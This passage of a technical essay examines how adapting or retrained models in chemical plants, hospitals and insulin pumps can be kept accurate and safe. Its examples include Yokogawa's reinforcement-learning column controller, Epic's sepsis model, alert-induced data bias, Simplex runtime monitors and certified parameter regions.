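Variation in temperature is not enough to estimate its effect on purity if the controller caused that variation. Suppose each extra degree raises purity by 0.5 points. If impurities in the feed lower purity by d points and the controller responds by raising the temperature 2d degrees, the two effects cancel exactly. In the records, the temperature then moves by several degrees while purity stays at 95%. A regression on these records would estimate that temperature has no effect, and a controller built on it would stop compensating for impurities.

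The direct remedy is a test signal, a series of small, deliberate changes unrelated to what is happening in the plant. If engineers switch the temperature up and down by an extra 1°C at random, purity rises and falls with it by 0.5 points, and they can recover the true effect by comparing purity with the test signal. The test reduces quality somewhat while it runs, and halving the size of the changes requires four times as many records for the same precision. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, write that conventional advanced control projects need extensive step testing and typically take seven to eight months. They work for Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, and its subsidiary KBC, which sell an alternative.

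Engineers can vary everything in a simulator without spoiling any product, but its model of cause and effect depends on how they build it. If they use design information, the model rests on physics and chemistry, though the real equipment may have aged since. A simulator fitted to past records will have the same gaps as those records. Donepudi and colleagues describe a simulator fitted to two years of process history, and Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* warns customers that a controller's performance depends on the quality of the data they provide.

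A model's offset is much easier to learn than its slopes because every laboratory sample reveals the offset, even if the plant's operating conditions have not changed for months. This is a good reason to let the offset adapt freely during operation and to change the slopes only after a test.

### Reinforcement learning on a distillation column

The best-known case of reinforcement learning in a working chemical plant is a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with nearly the same boiling point. ENEOS Materials has owned the plant, formerly JSR's, since April 2022. Two valves must keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Neither standard feedback control nor advanced process control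 had worked, so operators set the valves by hand. A Yokogawa consultant recalls in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that they adjusted them every 10 to 15 minutes.

Yokogawa (2022) describes how the two companies introduced the controller. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP to learn a control policy on it. They then checked the policy against past operating data, including how it responded to past problems. Next, they ran it on live data while experienced operators judged its instructions. The operators typed the valve settings into the control system themselves at this stage, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The policy moved the valves directly only after this stage, with the plant's existing safety interlocks still in place.

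The project began in August 2020, and the direct control test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The products met their specifications. Operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could stop it at any time and return to normal operation.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in total, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. The consultant said that by December 2025 the column had been running this way for nearly three years. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like it within 2%.

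These figures come from the seller and a satisfied customer. The 40% saving is measured against manual control, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would beat a conventional controller designed for the same job with the same effort. The controller's years of service are more persuasive, because a plant that could easily return to manual control would be unlikely to keep a bad controller running that long.

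### Did the controller learn while it ran?

The more detailed accounts suggest that the algorithm's parameters stayed fixed while it controlled the column, although Donepudi and colleagues describe it as "constantly learning". Training took place on a simulator, and the consultant says that Yokogawa develops its models and trains its agents on a separate system away from the plant. Staff at Yokkaichi said they were building a new model and could go right back to the current one if it didn't work. People work this way with a series of locked models, each with its own tests and a known fallback.

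The sources conflict about whether the same AI control model stayed in use after the 2022 shutdown. Yokogawa's announcement of March 2023 says that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president says that it did, despite those modifications and variations in the raw material. Donepudi and colleagues write that it needed no retraining. But Yokogawa's own account of the project says that a new, more stable version, modified using data from the first run, began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. Yokogawa may have improved a version that would have kept working anyway. Either way, most of the year-long test ran on the second version, so it can't show that the first would have worked for a year unchanged.

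The column is therefore good evidence that a policy trained beforehand can be robust to weather and ordinary variation, but it provides little evidence about whether a chemical plant can safely let a policy learn during operation.

A clean room at Yokogawa's own semiconductor plant in Komagane is a better example of learning on real equipment. Kanokogi's *Case Study AI Based Autonomous Control* reports that the same algorithm took over heating, cooling and humidity control there in 2020. On a slow day during a planned production outage, engineers let it experiment with the equipment, and after about 20 rounds it could run the system well enough for production. Those experiments provided excitation that normal operation would not have. The algorithm kept refining its model over the following months as production and the seasons changed, and gas consumption fell by 3.6%. Kanokogi, one of the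 algorithm's inventors, writes that the team deliberately chose an application with little safety risk. A large room warms and cools slowly, and a poor control setting is more likely to ruin sensors than to injure anyone.

Yokogawa's later projects have followed the Yokkaichi pattern. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several cooperating agents control the unit that removes acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and introduced them in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI control and a soft sensor as standard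 functions, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the controller still learns on a simulator and that the customer evaluates it before start-up.

### Combining small corrections with retraining

Plants have long adjusted a few numbers in a model, such as an offset added to its predictions, while keeping the rest fixed. The next laboratory sample shows whether the offset is wrong, engineers can calculate in advance how much weight each new measurement can have before the updates become unstable, and resetting the offset to zero restores the model the team tested. None of this holds for a neural network that changes thousands of weights. This experience also comes mostly from keeping products within specification, with separate safety systems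 to shut the plant down in an emergency, so it is weak evidence for letting a safety function adapt.

The newest methods keep the same structure. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* uses a large language model and Bayesian inference to work out what has changed in the plant, but adds only a bounded correction to the existing soft sensor's output. The method shrinks or drops this correction if the plant's records are ambiguous, the evidence conflicts, or conditions are too unlike any the plant has run in before.

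A bounded correction also helps a team decide when to retrain. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining a soft sensor when a monitoring measure stays beyond its threshold for several consecutive windows, and the offset can serve as that measure. Suppose a team limits the offset to 1 point and fouling adds 0.1 points to it each week. The offset will reach its limit after ten weeks, but the trend will be clear well before then, leaving time to build and test a candidate version. If one laboratory result suddenly implies a correction of 1.5 points, the team should first take another sample, because a mislabelled bottle is at least as likely as a real change in the process.

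## Hospitals and patients: slow outcomes and predictions that change treatment

Hospitals wait much longer for outcomes than plants wait for laboratory results, and most have few deaths to learn from. Staff also act on a prediction to stop it from coming true. If they succeed, the record contains a high predicted risk and no event, as it would if the model had been wrong.

### The Epic sepsis model

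Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids lowers the risk of death. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company, released a locked regression model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people who had not built the model. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays by adult patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than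 guessing and 1 is perfect. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic had reported better figures. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported AUROCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis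 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that several of Epic's models had lower and more variable results than the company had reported.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a large set of decision trees trained on local data. It predicts sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan, between August 2023 and March 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.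 With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

Version 2 is clearly better, but it still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The 60% excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7).

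All four health systems had fine-tuned version 2 on their own records, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of local training from the benefits of the new algorithm and the new definition of sepsis. The data also come from the period right after each system switched versions, so they don't show how fast version 2 will degrade.

Replacing version 1 has taken years. Michigan published version 1's poor results in 2021, but its data on version 2 in live use start in November 2024, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025. Conditions can change much faster. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) recall in *Emerging algorithmic bias* that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, changes in patients and their symptoms raised the number of alerts from one sepsis model by 43%, and staff temporarily switched the model off.

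### How fast predicted risks depart from observed ones

Most drift in hospital risk models is slower, and it usually affects the predicted probabilities before the ranking of patients. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before but overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

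*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the rate of kidney injury in these hospitals fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average at the end of the nine years would have overstated the risk by about a quarter.

They also describe a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish records from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Because EuroSCORE's formula was fixed, its average prediction could rise only if the patients had changed, for example by being older or sicker. The death rate fell even so, which means that covariate shift and concept drift occurred together.

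EuroSCORE's excess error grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points in ten years, or about 0.33 points a year. Even with yearly retraining and a pipeline that takes another year, the excess would peak at about 0.7 points by the formula r(L + P). A slow schedule can therefore handle such drift on average. But Davis and colleagues (2017) advise hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift rather than rely only on annual or twice-yearly updates.

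A model's performance can also appear to drop for reasons unrelated to its parameters. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number rose to about 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the kind of patients it was used on before, the number was still about 22. Retraining on all the patients might have made the model worse for the original group, for which it still worked well.

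Faulty data can have a similar effect. *Validation is not enough* (2026) found that missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with worsening calibration than changes in the patients were. A hospital should therefore check its data feeds and who is receiving scores before it changes any coefficients.

### When recalibration does as well as refitting

In the comparison of updating methods described earlier, refitting never beat recalibration. A hospital may also need only a few well-timed updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) cites a kidney-injury model whose developers monitored it for six years, retrained it once and recalibrated it twice. This schedule gave superior calibration in a comparison that included annual retraining.

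The largest of these tests is the 2025 study by Davis and colleagues, which covers 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them on operations from the next ten years. They used ADWIN, the drift detector that Dasari also tested, to detect worsening calibration. After each alarm, a procedure chose the mildest sufficient correction from a list that did not include refitting. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

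These updates kept all three models calibrated, but they restored accuracy only in the readmission model. Accuracy here means the share of patients a model puts on the correct side of a fixed threshold. The readmission model's sensitivity fell below its starting level, probably because its predicted risks were lower, so some patients who were later readmitted no longer reached the threshold.

The updates also helped some groups more than others. A single correction fitted to all patients mainly reflects the largest group. The pneumonia model had lost more accuracy for Black patients than for white patients, and recalibration helped both groups without closing the gap. The same model's calibration improved more for men than for women, who accounted for only about 9% of the operations.

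A single hospital would find it hard to copy this monitoring. The VA data contain about 130 deaths a month within 30 days of surgery. At the same rate, a hospital that performs 300 operations a month would have about three such deaths a month, and would need years of records to refit a mortality model. Such a hospital must often choose between adjusting the model's intercept and leaving the model alone.

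### Insulin pumps that adapt to one person

An automated insulin pump gets feedback much faster. The iLet, made by the US company Beta Bionics, treats people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in May 2023 for people aged six and over. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and the pump's software sets the dose.

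The user starts the pump by entering their body weight, which the software uses to calculate the first doses. After each glucose reading, the software raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin, and adds a correction dose if glucose is too high. It accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses. Over the following days, it revises its estimate of how much background insulin the user needs.

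The pump keeps separate insulin estimates for meals. The user tells it when breakfast, lunch or dinner is about to start and whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. The pump immediately gives about three quarters of the estimated insulin and supplies the rest through its five-minute decisions. It then uses the result to adjust future doses for that meal. Suppose the estimate for a usual breakfast is 8 units. The pump gives 6 at once and later has to add 4 instead of 2, so the meal needed 10. If the software moved its estimate a quarter of the way toward the actual need each time (a made-up figure), the next estimate would be 8.5 units and the next first dose about 6.4.

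The user can choose among three glucose targets, normally 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL. Neither the patient nor the doctor can alter the dosing formulas or order an extra correction from the pump. This prevents them from setting dangerous parameters by mistake, but leaves them little control if the pump adapts badly to an unusual patient.

The Bionic Pancreas Research Group published the pivotal trial, the main test supporting the device's clearance, in 2022. The trial enrolled 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 US centres and randomly assigned 219 to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over the past few months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group, while the other group's average was 7.7% at both points. The adjusted difference between the groups was 0.5 percentage points, and the iLet group spent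 no more time with very low glucose than the other group.

Severe low glucose occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual treatment. These rates reflect only about ten and three episodes, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial is good evidence that the pump improves glucose control, but it was too small and short to establish how often the pump causes rare harms.

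### A fixed rule for adapting and a newly trained model

Every iLet with the same software version uses the same rule to turn past readings and doses into the next dose. Only a small set of estimates about the individual user changes. The FDA could therefore assess the rule. The trial also tested the adaptation, because the pump started with little more than the body weight of each of the 219 users and had to learn the rest.

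Retraining a sepsis model gives it new coefficients or decision trees. Nobody has observed how the new version behaves, so it needs its own test. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues fine-tuned the same Epic product, yet the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A threshold tested at either of these two would have been badly wrong at the other.

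A retraining procedure is also a rule, so a hospital could in principle test it as the trial tested the pump, but with far fewer runs. The trial included 219 separate runs of the pump's rule, with feedback within hours. A hospital that retrains once a year gets one run a year, and an error in that run affects every patient at once. Replaying the procedure on past records provides more runs, but only under conditions that have already occurred.

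The rule in a pump can also change when its maker releases new software. A significant change requires another review by the FDA, unless the agency has authorised it in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

### How successful alerts corrupt the training data

Suppose 1,000 patients enter a hospital each month, and 200 of them have a warning sign such as falling blood pressure. Without early treatment, 40% of those 200 go into shock, as do 2.5% of the other 800. A model trained on these patients' records learns both rates, and the hospital sets it to raise an alert when the predicted risk exceeds 20%. Staff then treat all 200 flagged patients early, which prevents three quarters of the expected cases of shock. A year later, the hospital retrains the model on the latest records.

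| Patients | Events a month before the model | With alerts | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with the warning sign | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| 800 without it | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

In the new training data, only 10% of patients with the sign went into shock, so the retrained model puts their risk below the alert threshold. The alerts stop, and 60 preventable events a month return. If early treatment had prevented 75 of the 80 events, both groups would have had a rate of 2.5%, and the sign would have looked harmless.

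Ordinary monitoring makes this mistake more likely. While the alerts are working, the share of flagged patients who go into shock falls from 40% to 10%, and the share of shock cases the model flagged falls from 80% to 50%. A drift detector would register this as model failure. Recalibration is also unsafe here. An intercept correction that matches the new total of 40 events lowers the predicted risk for patients with the sign to about 17%, which also stops the alerts. It lowers the predicted risk for everyone else to 0.8%, although their true risk is still 2.5%.

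Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in 2023, using data on 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that, with sensitivity held at 90%, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged. If the losses are percentage points, the retrained model would falsely flag 90 to 390 more of every 1,000 survivors.

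Using one model can also make another less accurate. In another simulated scenario, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was built after a kidney injury model was already in use. A hospital therefore has to know which other alerts were running when it collected its training data. The size of the loss depends on how well the treatment works and how often staff act on the alerts, because ignored alerts don't distort the data. This means the simulated figures can't be applied directly to a particular hospital.

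With sepsis, the feedback can also work in the opposite direction, because an alert can create the label that makes it appear correct. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. They acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 went live, which is somewhat reassuring, but alerts could prevent some cases while adding labels to others, leaving the total almost unchanged.

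### Withholding alerts and recording treatment

The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random and observe what happens to those patients. In the example, withholding 10% of alerts affects 20 patients a month, of whom about eight go into shock instead of two. The hospital learns the true risk, but only by allowing about six preventable cases of shock a month. After one month, the measured rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so a precise estimate would require several times as many preventable cases.

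Withholding alerts from some patients is hard to justify once the hospital knows that the alerts save lives. It is much easier to justify before anyone knows whether they help, when a randomised comparison may be the only way to find out. A hospital can also introduce alerts one ward at a time and use the wards still waiting as a comparison. Withholding alerts only from patients just above the threshold would do less harm, but would provide no information about the patients at highest risk. Even a silent trial can be impractical. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

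Recording treatment puts no patient at extra risk. The hospital logs each alert, whether anyone saw it, and what treatment followed and when. Data scientists then include treatment in the model and use the model to estimate the risk without treatment. The iLet similarly records every dose it gives, so its software need not treat normal glucose after a large dose as a sign that the person needed no insulin.

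Hospital records are harder to interpret because staff choose whom to treat. Suppose they treat 160 of the 200 flagged patients and leave the 40 who look healthiest. If only four of those 40 go into shock, the untreated risk appears to be 10%, when it would have been 40% if none of the 200 had been treated. The model can correct for this only if the records contain whatever made the 40 look healthier. If staff treat every flagged patient, the records contain no untreated cases, much as a tightly controlled plant produces no data on what happens when the temperature changes. Davis and colleagues (2022) call for new updating methods that can handle this kind of confounding.

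Records from before the alerts began are free of this feedback, so a hospital should keep them and test every candidate version on them. If a candidate gives a much lower risk to patients with a known warning sign, the team needs a medical explanation, such as a new drug, before it accepts the change. But after several years of better treatment, these records overstate the risk for everyone, and the hospital again needs new evidence about what happens without an alert.

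## Keeping an adapting system within safe limits

Engineers can limit the harm an adapting model could do, including in versions nobody has tested yet, by checking each output before it takes effect and by restricting how far the parameters may move. Output checks suit controllers best, while limits on parameter changes also help with forecasts and diagnoses.

### One step of a Simplex controller

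The usual way to check a controller's outputs is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to try out new controllers on running equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network that keeps learning, proposes an action. A runtime monitor checks whether the action is safe. If it isn't, a fallback takes over, usually a simple, verified controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this separating capability from authority.

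The monitor has to check whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe, which is a stricter test than whether the plant is safe now. A lorry doing 80 km/h towards a wall 20 metres away has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers call a state recoverable if the fallback can take over in that state and keep the plant safe from then on.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built such a system for a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. The fallback was a conventional voltage controller. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the system went through these steps:

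1. The monitor reads the state x of the microgrid, and the network proposes an action u.
2. The monitor uses a model of the equipment to predict a safety measure h one step ahead. Engineers have proved beforehand that the fallback can recover from any state where h is positive. This h is called a barrier certificate.
3. The monitor subtracts λ, the largest error the prediction could have. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over.
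4. The monitor also checks that every variable is too far from its operating limits to cross one during the step. If any variable is too close, the fallback takes over.
5. If both checks pass, the network's action goes to the equipment.

Damare and colleagues tested whether this rule switches too early by replacing the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The fallback took over at 0.4921 kV on average, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the 0.4944 kV limit.

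The trained network never triggered the fallback in 100 ordinary runs on each of three microgrid layouts. Damare and colleagues then used an attack algorithm to search 100,000 starting states per layout for any that would make the network choose a dangerous action, and found five to eight on each. In all of these, the network broke the voltage limit when it ran alone, but the network and fallback together stayed within it. Ordinary testing would probably have missed failures this rare. The network was still worth having because, on the simplest layout, it brought the voltage to its target in an average of 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the fallback.

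The network also learned from these failures, using a scheme from *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that retrains it only while the fallback runs the plant. When the fallback kept control long enough to supply sufficient training data, the retrained network correctly handled all the dangerous states that had triggered the retraining. The test does not show whether it would handle others.

### Working out where to switch

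The same reasoning works with simple arithmetic on slower equipment. Suppose a reactor must never exceed 180°C, and no action open to the learned controller can heat it faster than 0.4°C per second. The monitor reads the temperature every 5 seconds, and the emergency cooling takes 10 seconds to start. Once it starts, the temperature rises by at most another 3°C before it falls. The thermometer may be wrong by 1°C. The fallback must therefore take over at

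180 − 0.4 × (5 + 10) − 3 − 1 = 170°C.

A monitor that waited for a reading of 180°C before intervening could let the reactor reach 190°C. Reading the temperature every second instead of every five seconds would give the learned controller another 1.6°C of operating range.

This margin depends on the fallback working as well as it did when engineers tested it, and drift affects the fallback too. If fouling weakens the cooling so that the temperature rises by 8°C after the fallback starts, instead of 3°C, a switch at 170°C allows a peak of 185°C. The learned controller may have adapted to the fouling even though the proof that the fallback is safe no longer holds. A plant therefore needs to retest its fallback on a schedule, even if the fallback has no learned parts.

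The learned controller's operating range also depends on what engineers can prove about the fallback. If they can only prove recovery from 165°C, the controller loses 5°C of useful range even if the fallback could recover from 170°C. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this loss for mobile robots by verifying several fallback controllers and choosing between them according to the situation.

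The system needs a separate rule for handing control back to the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. In the reactor, the learned controller might regain control only below 160°C, so that small fluctuations around 170°C don't cause repeated switching. A less drastic option is a shield, which changes only the unsafe part of an action, for example by limiting how far a heating valve may open. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can cause chattering, which is rapid back-and-forth changes in the controls.

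The fallback should also be a different kind of system from the learned controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate components remain vulnerable to the same design faults. Shared sensors matter as much as shared software. If the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback all use one thermometer that reads 10°C low, all three will receive a reading of 170°C when the reactor is at 180°C.

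### Limiting what the system can learn

A plant with a good fallback still has reason to limit learning. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SafeAdapt* that correcting unsafe actions as they occur can hide that a controller has forgotten how to behave safely. The plant stays safe, but the fallback has to correct the controller more and more often.

The simplest limit is a cap on each update. If a soft sensor's offset may move by at most 0.2 points per laboratory result, a mislabelled bottle does little damage, but a real shift of 1 point takes five results to correct. The team also needs a cap on the total distance from the reference version, because many small steps in one direction add up. In a neural network, the team can't infer much about behaviour from either cap, since a small change in one weight can have a large effect after passing through several layers.

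A team can also pause updates when the data look suspect, for instance when a reading freezes, timestamps arrive out of order or two instruments give conflicting readings. But data from a real upheaval look suspect too. A filter that rejected unusual demand readings would have stopped a French load model from learning in March 2020, when it most needed to. A pause should therefore alert someone and expire unless that person extends it, and the team should store the rejected data so the model can learn from them later if they prove genuine.

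Finally, the team should keep a fixed copy of the reference version so they can restore it. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how errors can build up in classifiers that adapt for a long time, until the model gives only a few different answers, whatever the input. Regular full resets remove the errors but also discard useful learning, so Lim and colleagues reset only parts of the model, and only when it seems close to this collapse. A reset must also cover the stored training data, or the restored model may learn the same errors again.

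### Certified parameter regions

Caps on parameter changes would be more useful if engineers knew how far each parameter could move before performance became unacceptable. The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, mentioned earlier, provide these limits. The method looks for the largest region around the current parameters in which every model meets a specification, such as at least 90% accuracy on the original task. In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

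A model with two parameters illustrates the calculation. Suppose it computes a score wx + b, with w = 2 and b = 1, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 6. A test case with x = 3 scores 7, and the alarm is correct. If w may vary between 1.9 and 2.1, and b between 0.8 and 1.2, the score must lie between 1.9 × 3 + 0.8 = 6.5 and 2.1 × 3 + 1.2 = 7.5, so every model within these ranges gets this case right. A case with x = 2.6 could score anywhere from 5.74 to 6.66, so it counts as a possible error. If 95 of 100 test cases are certain to stay correct, every model within these ranges is at least 95% accurate on all 100.

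For a neural network, the method passes such intervals through the network layer by layer. An optimiser widens the box, with a penalty that rises whenever the guaranteed performance falls below the requirement, and a final check certifies the result. After that, any learning method may propose updates. If an update would move w to 2.3, the software sets w to 2.1, the nearest value inside the box. The guarantee holds whatever data produced the update, even if an attacker chose the data.

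The certificate holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the original task. Accuracy on the sample can exceed true accuracy by luck, so the method requires a margin of √(ln(1/β)/2N), where N is the number of cases and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 cases and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so every model in the box must score at least 93.9% on the sample to guarantee 90% accuracy. With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.2 points. Strictly, these cases should also be separate from those used to shape the box.

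Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, photographs, hate speech and product or social-media text in several languages. A small network learned the digits two at a time. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region, compared with 16 for ordinary training, so the method needs only modest computing time. Across the tests, accuracy was often similar to that of methods that discourage forgetting without guarantees. In the photograph and text tests, however, the later updates changed only a small final part of a large pre-trained model.

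The restriction on learning can be severe. In one digit test, a network confined to the basic region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accounting for each weight's importance when choosing the region raised this to at most 39%. Accuracy reached 73% when the method could also use sample data from the second task in advance. A plant might have such data before a planned change of supplier, but nobody would have had it before the first lockdown. The problem is worse in deep networks because the intervals grow looser with every layer, which may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

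Concept drift is a more basic problem. Suppose the specification requires 90% accuracy on last year's patients, and a new treatment has since changed the outcome for a quarter of such patients. A model that predicts today's outcomes perfectly would score only 75% on the old records, so the certified region excludes it. People then have to write a new specification and compute a new region, which is close to a full retraining cycle.

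Anisimov and colleagues apply the same idea to controllers, where the specification can be a list of forbidden actions. This suits changing conditions better, since a reactor's temperature limit stays the same when its raw material changes. In their main test, a program crossed a small grid without falling into holes, then had to learn a grid with the holes in different places. They checked how well each method kept the program safe on the old grid.

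| Method of updating | Safe choices in the old grid's dangerous positions | Old-grid runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Certified region | 100% | 100% |

All three methods learned to cross the new grid. Averages can be misleading, though. The controller in the first row chose safely in 88% of the dangerous positions but still fell in nine runs out of ten. The guarantee covers only the old holes and requires a complete list of dangerous positions. Such a list is easy to write for a grid of 16 squares, but the method does not yet handle values that vary continuously, such as temperatures and pressures in a chemical plant.

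### When a wrong answer looks like a right one

Output checks work well for controllers because engineers can often tell from the current state and a proposed action whether trouble will follow. They can rarely do this for forecasts and diagnoses. Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor cannot directly check properties that depend on future behaviour or hidden physical states. Whether a forecast is right depends on tomorrow's demand, and whether a diagnosis is right may depend on a hidden infection.

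A check that accepts demand forecasts from 20 to 45 GW will catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a forecast of 30 GW when demand turns out to be 34 GW, because both figures are ordinary. Similarly, a predicted sepsis risk of 3% looks plausible whether the patient is well or has an infection the model has missed.

A monitor can compare the adapting model's forecast with the reference version's and flag large differences. This catches a model that has gone wrong by itself, but it also flags one that has correctly followed a change. During the French lockdown, a rule that kept forecasts within 2% of the unadapted model's would have blocked much of the correction, because that model was wrong by almost 5% on average.

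A diagnostic system also has no output that is always safe. Operators can usually cool a reactor down, but a hospital can't treat every patient for sepsis, and a patient may die if no alarm sounds. The practical fallback is ordinary care that doesn't depend on the alarm, so nurses have to keep taking and reading observations themselves. Limiting the action that follows a prediction is often better than judging the prediction. A grid operator can hold spare generation against forecast errors, and an insulin pump can cap each dose whatever its software has learned.

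### Bad data that outlast the fault

An adapting model keeps the error from a faulty sensor after the sensor is repaired, whereas a locked model is harmed only while the fault lasts. In the earlier example of the broken meter, the estimate fell from 100 to 94.9. If someone repairs the meter at that point, the estimate is still only 97.5 after 14 correct readings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the results of their actions, also warns that both accidental errors and those caused by deliberate manipulation can persist through updates.

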